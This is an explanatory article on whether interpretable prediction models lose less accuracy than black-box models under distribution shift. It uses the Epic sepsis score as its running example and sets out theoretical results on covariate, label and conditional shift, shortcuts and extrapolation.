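# Do interpretable models hold up better than black-box models when the data change?

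## What are interpretable models, black boxes and distribution shift?

A prediction model is a formula that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. A computer usually fits the formula to past records. Hospitals, for example, use a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to score the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. The records used to fit the score often come from other hospitals or earlier years. A difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and models often become less accurate when one occurs. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls less for models simple enough for a person to read.

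Epic Systems, an American vendor of health-record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. External validation means testing a finished model on data from another institution, region or period. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) externally validated the Epic model on 38,455 hospitalizations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the validation at Michigan found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

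In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the source that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on cases from a different source. The change of source may not explain the whole gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's, because the two evaluations also used different methods. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. The definition alone can change the measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the score on one set of 198,494 hospital encounters and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they applied.

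### Interpretable models and black boxes

The first version of Epic's score is a penalized logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each input $x_j$ by a fixed weight $b_j$, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

"Penalized" means that the fitting procedure counts large weights against a model, which keeps them small. Anyone with the list of weights could check a patient's score with a pocket calculator. But the formula is proprietary, which makes it a black box as Rudin (2018) uses the term in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an influential argument for readable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for a person to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Large neural networks are usually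 too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is secret, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

In the strict sense, an interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Rudin's definition is looser and varies by field. A model is interpretable under it if the model's form obeys some constraint that makes it useful to people, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as a certain input rises. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate fully interpretable models from partly interpretable ones. They prefer fully interpretable models for most problems with tabular data, where each column is meaningful in itself, such as age or number of past strokes. The strict sense is the one that matters if people are supposed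 to catch errors by reading the model.

A scoring system is the simplest example. Rudin reproduces one that predicts re-arrest within three years of release from five conditions about age and past arrests. Four conditions add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. This is a logistic regression with whole-number weights. An additive model is more flexible. It replaces each weight with a curve and sums the curves, so risk can rise steeply with age after 70 and hardly at all before. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. A reader can plot each curve and each pair term.

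Simplicity, sparsity and openness are separate properties, though people often associate them. Epic's first model is simple in form but closed. An additive model can be entirely open and still be hard to follow, since 25 features make 300 possible pairs, and nobody can hold 300 surface plots in mind while working out why one patient scored high. Sparsity means using few input features or few terms. A neural network that takes only four vital signs is sparse in its inputs, but that doesn't make it easier to follow. Decision trees can be hard to read too. Rudin points out that common tree-building algorithms may use 200 conditions where 5 would reach the same accuracy, and she cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two.

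Sparse models do not come about by luck. The fitting procedure minimizes

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where size is the number of terms or rules and $\lambda$ is the error one would accept to be rid of one of them. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a further term gets in only if it cuts training error by at least one percentage point. All of that accounting happens on the training data.

### How the data can change

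Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome, here sepsis or no sepsis. The data from a hospital follow a joint distribution, which one can split in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In the standard definition of covariate shift, the frequency or range of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the risk for any given set of inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that some such assumption is needed because, if source and target may differ in any way, the data in general cannot determine the right predictions for the target. Something like covariate shift happened to Epic's sepsis score in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals had cancelled elective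 operations, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, and those who remained were sicker on average. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts that April, after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so it shows that the inputs changed but not whether the score got worse.

Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, $P(Y)$, while patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it. At the Massachusetts hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, sepsis by the most common research definition occurred in 3.9% of encounters at academic centres, 2.3% at community hospitals and 0.9% at small rural "critical access" hospitals. Suppose a score catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. About one alert in four would be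 right at 3.9% incidence, but only about one in fifteen at 0.9%. The AUC would stay the same, because it measures how well the score ranks septic patients above non-septic ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The Massachusetts figures fit this pattern well. AUC was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89 across the hospital types, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure of how often alerts are right, was 0.25 at the academic centres and 0.12 at the smallest hospitals.

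Strictly, label shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, but it multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor. If the sepsis rate falls from 3.9% to 0.9%, a 20% risk becomes about 5%, and a logistic regression can be corrected by changing only the constant $b_0$. Until someone makes that change, the model will be less well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities will agree less closely with observed frequencies.

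Conditional shift has no such general remedy. The relation between inputs and outcome changes, so a reading that used to signal danger signals less of it, or none. COVID-19 may have caused this as well as the change in patient mix. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* traces the shutdown at Michigan to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which makes sense if a virus was now causing many of the fevers. The relation can also differ within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single hospital and found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients in a service as well as the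 strength of the link, so these percentages probably overstate the contrast. Creatinine and white-cell counts, both routine signs, failed to separate septic from other patients in some services; only lactate worked in all nine. Scores with fixed rules discriminated less well where the variables they used were less predictive, while machine-learning models held steadier. This is only limited evidence against simple rules, because the learned model was built on data from across the same hospital and was not moved to a new setting.

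In practice, all of these shifts happen together when a model moves to a new setting. When Epic's sepsis score moves from a community hospital to a large referral centre, sepsis is more common, patients stay longer, and more of the infections begin on the ward, where they are harder to predict.

One cause of conditional shift is a spurious proxy, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect infection, so the feature relies on their judgement. It predicts sepsis very well where doctors are quick and thorough, but gives a later signal where they order late. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this predictor among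 the likely reasons for the model's poor performance outside Epic's own tests. In the best-known example from a complicated model, a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, a mark of the X-ray machine, when it should have relied on the lungs.

### Drop and level

Suppose a black-box score classifies 90% of patients correctly at the first hospital and 80% at the second, while a five-line points system goes from 78% to 75%. The black box loses ten percentage points of accuracy and the points system loses three, but the second hospital should still buy the black box because it is more accurate there. A good deal of confusion about robustness comes from reporting the drop (the accuracy lost) as though it were the level (the accuracy that remains), or the reverse.

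To overtake the black box, the simple model has to drop less, by a margin larger than the black box's initial lead. Here the lead was 12 points and the drops differ by 7. A more severe shift or a smaller initial lead might close the gap, which is why it matters so much whether interpretable models start out behind at all.

Even a useless model can show only a small drop in performance when the data change. A model that predicts "no sepsis" for every patient never finds a case, but its accuracy rises from 93% to 98% when it moves from a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis to one where 2% do.

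Comparing models by their level of performance can also mislead if the models were not treated the same way. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its score, built from gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Wong and colleagues validated both versions at four health systems in 2026 and measured an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old regression and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the trees. The trees did better at every site, and their performance varied less between sites. But each site had first tuned the trees on its own past patients, whereas the regression kept its fixed coefficients, and Epic had also reworked the model in response to earlier criticism. The study has no results for the trees without tuning. It is good evidence that hospitals should prefer the new version, but it provides almost no evidence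 on whether complexity helps or hurts when a model is moved to a new site.

### Where the dispute comes from

Rudin criticizes the practice, in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice and medicine, of building a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases. She therefore recommends using an interpretable model from the start, provided it is as accurate as the black box.

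Rudin holds that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, which has 130-odd inputs. She also describes work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. Algorithms there differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models to find and fix faults in the data brought much larger gains. Rudin and colleagues concede that extreme sparsity nearly always reduces accuracy somewhat, and that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images and sound.

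This evidence bears far more on a model's starting accuracy than on what happens after the model is moved to a new setting. The Broward comparison comes from one county, and the algorithm built its three rules from that county's own records, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. Rudin and colleagues assert that users need to troubleshoot a model in real time when the data change, and that this is much harder with a black box. That is plausible, but testing it requires experiments with people because it is a claim about how they work with models.

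Why should an accurate simple model exist in the first place? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, a notion that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and takes its name from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the best model in the class. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

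$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

Data are finite and noisy, so many quite different models often fit them about equally well. A set of models this large and varied probably includes some that a simpler model can approximate closely, and the simpler model then belongs to the set too. Rudin offers this as a conjecture about how often accurate simple models exist, and she allows that they may be hard to find.

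The argument has a gap for a hospital that is importing a score, because membership in the Rashomon set depends only on error at the first hospital. Two short scores, one built on lactate and blood pressure and the other on antibiotic orders, may perform equally well there but differently on a ward with other prescribing habits. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that good models stay nearly as good as the best under a small covariate shift, but a change in prescribing is a conditional shift. A large Rashomon set still lets someone who knows the second hospital choose the lactate score and lose little or no accuracy at the first.

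People in this dispute often combine three claims, though each could be true without the others. The boldest is that simple models lose less accuracy when the data change. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) derives a version of it, under assumptions that the paper itself calls strong. A more modest claim is that simple models may lose just as much accuracy, but people can better foresee how much and where. The third is that people can find a model's shortcuts by reading it. Rudin writes that if the X-ray team had used an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the "portable" problem "would never have gone unnoticed", although the team did notice it, in a neural network. On this view, the protection comes from a person who finds the shortcut and removes it, so a simple model that nobody reads has no special advantage.

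The main objection is that sparse models also pick up proxies. In one pneumonia model, for example, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A procedure limited to five features will keep the five that predict best in the training records, and an antibiotic order could easily be one of them at a hospital with alert doctors.

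## Why might a simpler model hold up better, or worse, when the data change?

A flexible model can learn bends, thresholds and interactions that exist only at the hospital that supplied its training records, and then wrongly apply them at another hospital. A linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, cannot represent these patterns, so people usually expect simple models to hold up better when the data change. The usual objection is that a model too simple for the real relation is always somewhat wrong, and the size of its error depends on the patients. Theorists have proved versions of both arguments, but for different kinds of shift.

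### A case in which the linear model wins

Lin, Hou and colleagues prove a version of the first argument in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. Suppose a model predicts a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Write $m_s(X)$ for the average outcome among patients with inputs $X$ at the source hospital, where the training data come from, and $m_t(X)$ for the same average at the target hospital. Assume that both contain the same linear part $\ell$ and differ only in a nonlinear part:

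$$m_s(X)=\ell(X)+g_s(X), \qquad m_t(X)=\ell(X)+g_t(X)$$

The nonlinear parts are what a weighted sum of the inputs cannot capture, such as a sharp rise above some threshold. Let $\|g\|^2$ be the average of $g(X)^2$ over patients, which measures how large a nonlinear part is. Let $\langle g_s,g_t\rangle$ be the average of $g_s(X)\,g_t(X)$, which is positive when the two parts mostly shift predictions in the same direction for the same patients.

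Now compare two ideal models, both fitted at the source with unlimited data. The flexible one learns $\ell+g_s$ and the linear one learns only $\ell$. At the target, the linear model misses $g_t$ and the flexible model misses $g_t-g_s$, so their mean squared errors are

$$R_t(f_L)=\|g_t\|^2+\sigma_t^2, \qquad R_t(f_F)=\|g_t-g_s\|^2+\sigma_t^2$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is noise that neither model can predict. Expanding the square and subtracting gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

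$$\text{extra target error of the flexible model}=\|g_s\|^2-2\langle g_s,g_t\rangle$$

The first term is the cost of taking the source's nonlinear rule to a place where it may not apply. The second is what the rule earns to the extent that it still works. Dividing by $\|g_s\|^2$ turns this into a threshold. The linear model has the lower target error when

$$A=\frac{\langle g_s,g_t\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}<\frac12$$

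If $\|g_s\|^2=1$ and $A=0.3$, the flexible model's extra error is $1-0.6=0.4$, so the linear model has the lower error. If $A$ is instead $0.8$, the extra error is $1-1.6=-0.6$, and the flexible model has the lower error.

The formula is about error at the target, and the drop in performance from source to target follows a different rule. At the source, the flexible model's error was lower than the linear model's by $\|g_s\|^2=1$. At $A=0.8$, its error at the target is still lower by 0.6, so it remains the better choice even though its performance dropped by 0.4 more. If noise is equally large at both hospitals, the flexible model has the larger drop whenever $A$ is below 1, but it has the higher error at the target only when $A$ is below ½.

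Real training sets are finite, so both fitted models also contain estimation error. Call its average squared size $V_F$ for the flexible model and $V_L$ for the linear one. The linear model then wins when

$$A<\frac12+\frac{V_F-V_L}{2\|g_s\|^2}$$

With $\|g_s\|^2=1$ and a gap of 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.75. At $A=0.6$, the ideal flexible model would outperform the simpler model by 0.2, but the fitted one does worse than the simpler model by 0.3. Small samples, noisy measurements and many candidate interactions can widen the gap, though careful penalization may keep it small.

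This version needs a further assumption, which Lin and colleagues call strong. Averaged over many possible training sets, the flexible model's estimation error must be unrelated to the difference $g_t-g_s$. Penalized fitting breaks this assumption because a penalty systematically shrinks the nonlinear part that the model learns. A flexible model that keeps only a fraction $k$ of $g_s$ has an extra target error of $k^2-2kA$ relative to the linear model. At $A=0.3$, the linear model has a lower error than a flexible model that keeps all of $g_s$ (a difference of +0.4), but a slightly higher error than one that keeps half (−0.05). For any positive $A$, keeping a small enough fraction of the nonlinear rule gives a lower error than keeping none. But $A$ depends on the target, so the right fraction can't be determined from the source data.

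The proposition also assumes that the inputs follow the same distribution at both hospitals, and it covers only squared error on a numerical outcome. A sepsis alert is a yes-or-no decision, so it would need its own analysis.

### Why nonlinear rules might be the unstable ones

Nothing so far implies that $A$ is usually small. Lin and colleagues suggest one way in which it could be. Suppose an unrecorded factor $U$ affects the outcome with strength $a$:

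$$Y=\ell_0(X)+aU+\varepsilon$$

The best prediction from $X$ alone replaces $U$ with its expected value given $X$, which gives $\ell_0(X)+a\,E_e[U\mid X]$ at hospital $e$. The effect $a$ may be the same at every hospital while the relationship between $X$ and $U$ differs.

Suppose a model predicts the length of hospital stays from records that omit chemotherapy, which lengthens stays. At a hospital with a large cancer ward, most patients with very low white-cell counts are on chemotherapy, so a flexible model learns to predict a steep rise in length of stay at very low counts. At a hospital without such a ward, low counts usually have other causes and most of the rise disappears, but the flexible model still predicts it.

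However, a rise at one end of the scale also tilts the best straight line through the data, so the linear model would pick up some of the cancer ward's effect too. Proposition 1 requires the link between $X$ and $U$ to change only in its nonlinear part, which is a demanding condition. If the linear part changes too, both models keep using the old line at the new hospital and have the same extra error as a result. If only the linear part changes, then $g_t=g_s$, $A$ equals 1, and the flexible model's error is lower by the full $\|g_s\|^2$.

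Restricting a model to linear effects does not exclude a yes-or-no input such as the antibiotic order in Epic's first sepsis model. Such an input takes only two values, so its effect is always linear and a single weight can describe it exactly, leaving interactions aside.

Noisy records also weaken the curved parts of a relation more than the linear part. Let $Z$ be a patient's true state and $X$ the recorded measurement, both normally distributed with correlation $r$. Predicting from $X$ instead of $Z$ multiplies the linear component of the relation by $r$, the quadratic by $r^2$ and the cubic by $r^3$. At $r=0.5$, half of the linear component remains, but only a quarter of the quadratic and an eighth of the cubic. With poor measurement, a model therefore gains less from fitting curvature, and the curvature is harder to estimate. However, a purely quadratic relation stays quadratic as it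 becomes weaker.

### When the patients change but the relation does not

Under covariate shift, a simpler model can do worse because it may be misspecified, meaning that its model class does not contain the true relation. For example, when someone fits a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where along the curve most of the patients fall, so it changes when the patients' distribution shifts.

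A simpler model can hold up worse even when nothing about the disease has changed. Suppose that $y=x^2$ at both hospitals, without noise, and that $x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 at the source hospital and 2 at the target. The best line at the source, $y=2x$, has a mean squared error of 2 there and 7 at the target. The best line for the target patients, $y=4x-3$, would have an error of only 2. A model with an $x^2$ term has no error at either hospital, so the line is less accurate at both and its error increases more between them.

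The standard repair is to refit the line and count each source patient in proportion to how much more common such patients are at the target:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

In the example this ratio is $e^{x-1.5}$, so a patient with $x=3$ gets a weight of about 4.5 and one with $x=0$ a weight of about 0.2. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that with large samples this ratio is the optimal weight for a misspecified model, whereas a correctly specified model does best with no weighting. With moderate samples the best weight lies between this ratio and no weighting. A hospital that buys a finished score cannot refit it, so if the score is misspecified, the hospital has to use the line fitted to the source data.

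Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result for correctly specified models to finite samples. They proved that for a broad range of such models no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor, even one designed around the target. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the avoidable error at the target is at most

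$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and the matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much information source and target inputs carry about each coefficient. Without a shift, the trace is simply the number of coefficients. In linear regression it quadruples if the target inputs spread twice as widely in every direction. A richer model therefore pays for each coefficient even when its shape is right, and a shift of this kind multiplies the bill. With few training cases, that can cost more than a slightly wrong shape would.

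Flexible models can be misspecified too. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the true relation lies outside the chosen class of curves, for example because it jumps and the class contains only smooth curves, the fitted model ends up as the best approximation for the source patients, just as a line does. They argue that adding parameters helps under covariate shift because it brings the class closer to containing the true relation. By the same reasoning, a readable model with the right shape avoids this problem, and a single plotted curve would fit the $x^2$ example perfectly.

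### A bound with terms on both sides

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a general bound on the error of a yes-or-no classifier after a shift. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models under consideration and $h$ any model in it. Draw $m'$ patients from each hospital, without their outcomes. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

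The left side, $\epsilon_T(h)$, is the share of target patients whom the model misclassifies, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source patients it misclassifies. A more flexible class of models usually contains one with lower source error, so flexible models have an advantage on this term.

Two models in the class may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other. Half the divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between the two hospitals' disagreement rates over all pairs of models. If two models disagree on 5% of source patients and 25% of target patients, half the divergence is 0.20 or more. The error rates of these two models differ by at most 5 percentage points at the source, so the source data give little basis for choosing between them, but at the target their error rates may differ by as much as 25 points. Adding models to the class adds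 pairs, so the divergence can only grow or stay the same.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that the training data do not specify which of many equally good models to use, and these models may perform very differently after a shift. It is a drawback of a large Rashomon set, and it affects sparse models more than one might expect. A hundred candidate inputs allow about 75 million different sets of five, so a class of five-input scores can be enormous even though each score fits on a card. Limiting which inputs the scores may use helps more than limiting how many. If the class contains only scores built on lactate and blood pressure, no change in prescribing can raise the divergence, so long as the distribution of those two measurements stays the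 same.

The square-root term accounts for having to estimate the divergence from a sample. It depends on $d$, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with ten inputs, $d$ is 11. With 10,000 patients from each hospital and $\delta=0.05$, the term is about 0.60 for these classifiers, which alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. With a million patients from each hospital, it falls to 0.07, but it is still 0.68 for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

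The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the model in $\mathcal H$ that makes this sum smallest. A richer class can only lower $\lambda$ or leave it unchanged. Conditional shift enters the bound through this term. If the two hospitals have identical inputs but the correct answer differs for 10% of patients, $\lambda$ is at least 0.10 for every class, since any model must be wrong about those patients at one hospital or the other. Unlike the divergence, $\lambda$ can't be checked without outcomes from the target.

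A richer class of models tends to reduce the source error and $\lambda$, but it tends to increase the divergence and the sampling term. A hospital cannot use the bound to choose between two models, because the one with the weaker guarantee may still make fewer errors. The bound does show how simplicity can help, since models in a restricted class have less room to disagree with one another at the new hospital. But the class may contain no model that works well at both hospitals.

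### Models with more parameters than they need

An overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit every training case exactly. If complexity alone made models fragile, overparameterized models should be the most fragile.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, found the opposite in a setting where they could calculate the error exactly. Their model passes the inputs through a layer of random units and fits weights only to that layer's outputs, so its size is the number of units. The inputs are normally distributed, the true relation is linear plus noise, and only the spread of the inputs changes between training and use. Error peaks when there are about as many units as training cases. Beyond that peak, adding units never increases the error on shifted data or widens the gap between shifted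 and unshifted error.

This is good evidence against the idea that having more parameters makes a model fragile, but not against linear models. When inputs have the same overall scale in training and use, the largest model in the theory, with infinitely many units, has the same error formula as ridge regression, a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights. The setting also suits linear models perfectly, because the true relation is linear and never changes.

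Larger models can do worse when the training data contain shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models on two sets of images. In one, the models had to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the training photographs contained few blond men, so gender worked as a shortcut. In the other, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers measured worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst. This is the error that would matter if the model were used where blond men, or waterbirds on land, were common.

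| Task | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit every training case |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error moved the other way and improved with size.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that a model that fits every training case has to memorize the cases its general rule gets wrong, and that training favours rules that leave fewer cases to memorize. In their simulated data, the shortcut pointed the wrong way in 10% of 3,000 cases, so a model that relied on it had to memorize 300. The genuine features were noisy enough that the best rule based on them would get about 16% of cases wrong, or about 480, so training favoured the shortcut. If the shortcut failed in half the cases, relying on it would mean memorizing 1,500, and training would favour the genuine features. Consistent with this explanation,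 large models beat all the small ones on the worst group in simulations where the groups were the same size.

This result is limited evidence about readable models, partly because the small models were not readable themselves. One was a narrow neural network and the other a regression on 90 random combinations of image features. They also succeeded only because the researchers knew which images belonged to the rare groups and gave those images extra weight in training. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. People usually fit a sparse clinical score without such weights, often without knowing that a shortcut exists.

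The harm from size also disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues changed the training data. They discarded cases at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the hair-colour images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the 25.6% of the best small model, and about the same average error. The two papers' results are compatible because they study different shifts. Extra parameters are harmless or helpful when only the spread of the inputs changes, but when a shortcut stops predicting the outcome, they let a model memorize the exceptions to the shortcut instead of learning a more reliable pattern from them.

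### Complicated models that learn simple rules

Neural networks often learn simple rules, whereas the case for simple models assumes that a complicated model will learn a complicated one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. They trained networks of several designs and then scrambled one kind of feature at a time. Scrambling the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the simple one lowered it to about 0.5, which is chance. This showed that the networks relied entirely on the simple feature.

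This result weakens the argument that flexible models fail because they pick up intricate local detail, since these networks could have used such detail and did not. It also weakens the case for simple models, because shortcuts tend to be simple, such as a word printed on an X-ray or the colour of a background. If the stable signal is the complex one, a preference for simplicity leads to the shortcut, and a person who insists on a short readable rule imposes the same preference.

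Early demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial images because no one had a rigorous general definition of a feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) gave a definition and showed that networks with a single hidden layer have the bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm some groups even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's.

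*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has the most relevant result for readable models because it starts with penalized linear regression. It quantifies exactly how much such a model relies on a spurious feature and proves a trade-off between that reliance and the error on new cases from the training source, so using the shortcut can improve in-distribution accuracy. A linear model that relies on antibiotic orders may therefore be fitting its source data as well as it can, and it would score better for doing so when tested on other patients from the same hospital. The analysis also applies to overparameterized nonlinear models, which suggests that reliance on shortcuts has common causes in simple and complicated models.

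### When each kind of model wins

With a small change, Proposition 1 also covers the arguments about curves. The subtraction used to derive it doesn't assume that both hospitals have the same inputs. Let $g_t$ be what the source's line misses at the target, and take all averages over target patients. Given enough data, the linear model then predicts better at the target exactly when $A$ is below ½.

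Under pure covariate shift the relation has not changed, so $g_t$ equals $g_s$ and $A$ equals 1 wherever the patients are. The flexible model then has the lower error if it has enough data to learn the curve. In the $x^2$ example, the difference in error grows from 2 at the source to 7 at the target. If the relation also changes, so that the target keeps the line $y=2x$ but only 30% of the departure from it, the linear model's error at the target is 0.63 and the flexible model's is 3.43. The two errors are equal when the target keeps 50% of the departure.

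Scarce training data shift the crossover between the two models in the linear model's favour, and a penalty that keeps the flexible model close to linear shifts it back. Neither helps if a single feature with a linear effect, such as an antibiotic order, no longer predicts the outcome in the same way at a new hospital. Both models will have learned to rely on that feature unless it was left out, and a model built without it will do better there.

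Lin and colleagues point to additive models, shallow trees and models with a handful of interactions as choices between a linear model and a black box. They recommend adding complexity in steps and checking whether each gain holds up on data from a whole hospital or year that was held out. An additive model can keep a curve that holds everywhere, which a linear model would lose, and still leave out interactions that hold at only one hospital. It can also learn a local curve like the one from the cancer ward, but someone can see that curve on a plot and question it.

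## Do simple models predict better in regions the training data did not cover?

Under covariate shift, a new hospital may admit patients unlike any in the training records. Reweighting can't help with these patients, because the records contain no similar cases to weight more heavily. Predictions for them depend on extrapolation, meaning how the model extends its learned pattern beyond the training data.

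Suppose that $y=x^2$ without noise, that $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the training data, and that the new cases are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The line that best fits the training data is $y=x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of 0.006 in training and 1.34 on the new cases. A decision tree divides the training cases into groups and predicts each group's average outcome. Every $x$ above 1 falls in the last group, so a finely divided tree predicts about 1 for all the new cases and has an error of 2.53 on them. A quadratic has no error, though it has one more term than the line.

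The order changes if the true curve is $y=\sqrt{x}$. The best quadratic fits the training cases more closely than the best line (an error of 0.0004 against 0.0022), but it turns downward at $x=1.2$ while the true curve keeps rising. On the new cases, the quadratic has about twice the line's error, and a constant prediction of 1 has a lower error than either.

| Prediction beyond $x=1$ | Error if $y=x^2$ | Error if $y=\sqrt{x}$ |
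|---|---|---|
| Best line through the training data | 1.34 | 0.074 |
| Flat at the last value | 2.53 | 0.062 |
| Straight on at the curve's final slope | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Best quadratic | 0 | 0.154 |

Accuracy outside the training data depends on whether the model's shape suits the curve, and knowing that a model is simple is little help in judging that. The third row counts against the usual argument for simple models, because a common kind of black box extrapolates in roughly that way.

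### How neural networks extrapolate

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Its predictions therefore consist of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever beyond the outermost breakpoint. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks' predictions become straight almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted lines to those predictions, $R^2$ was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. They also proved that the slope approaches a constant with distance from the data, but only for infinitely wide networks with two layers. In experiments, they found the same pattern in ordinary networks of many sizes.

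Extrapolating in a straight line works well near the edge of the training data but badly far from it. A network that continued $x^2$ from $x=1$ at its slope there would predict 3 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4, and 19 at $x=10$, where the true value is 100. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

When the true relation is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate it correctly, but only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one side of zero. Linear regression has an advantage here because it assumes the relation is linear, which is true in this case. It can recover the relation even when all the training inputs are positive, provided they vary enough to separate the effects of the different inputs.

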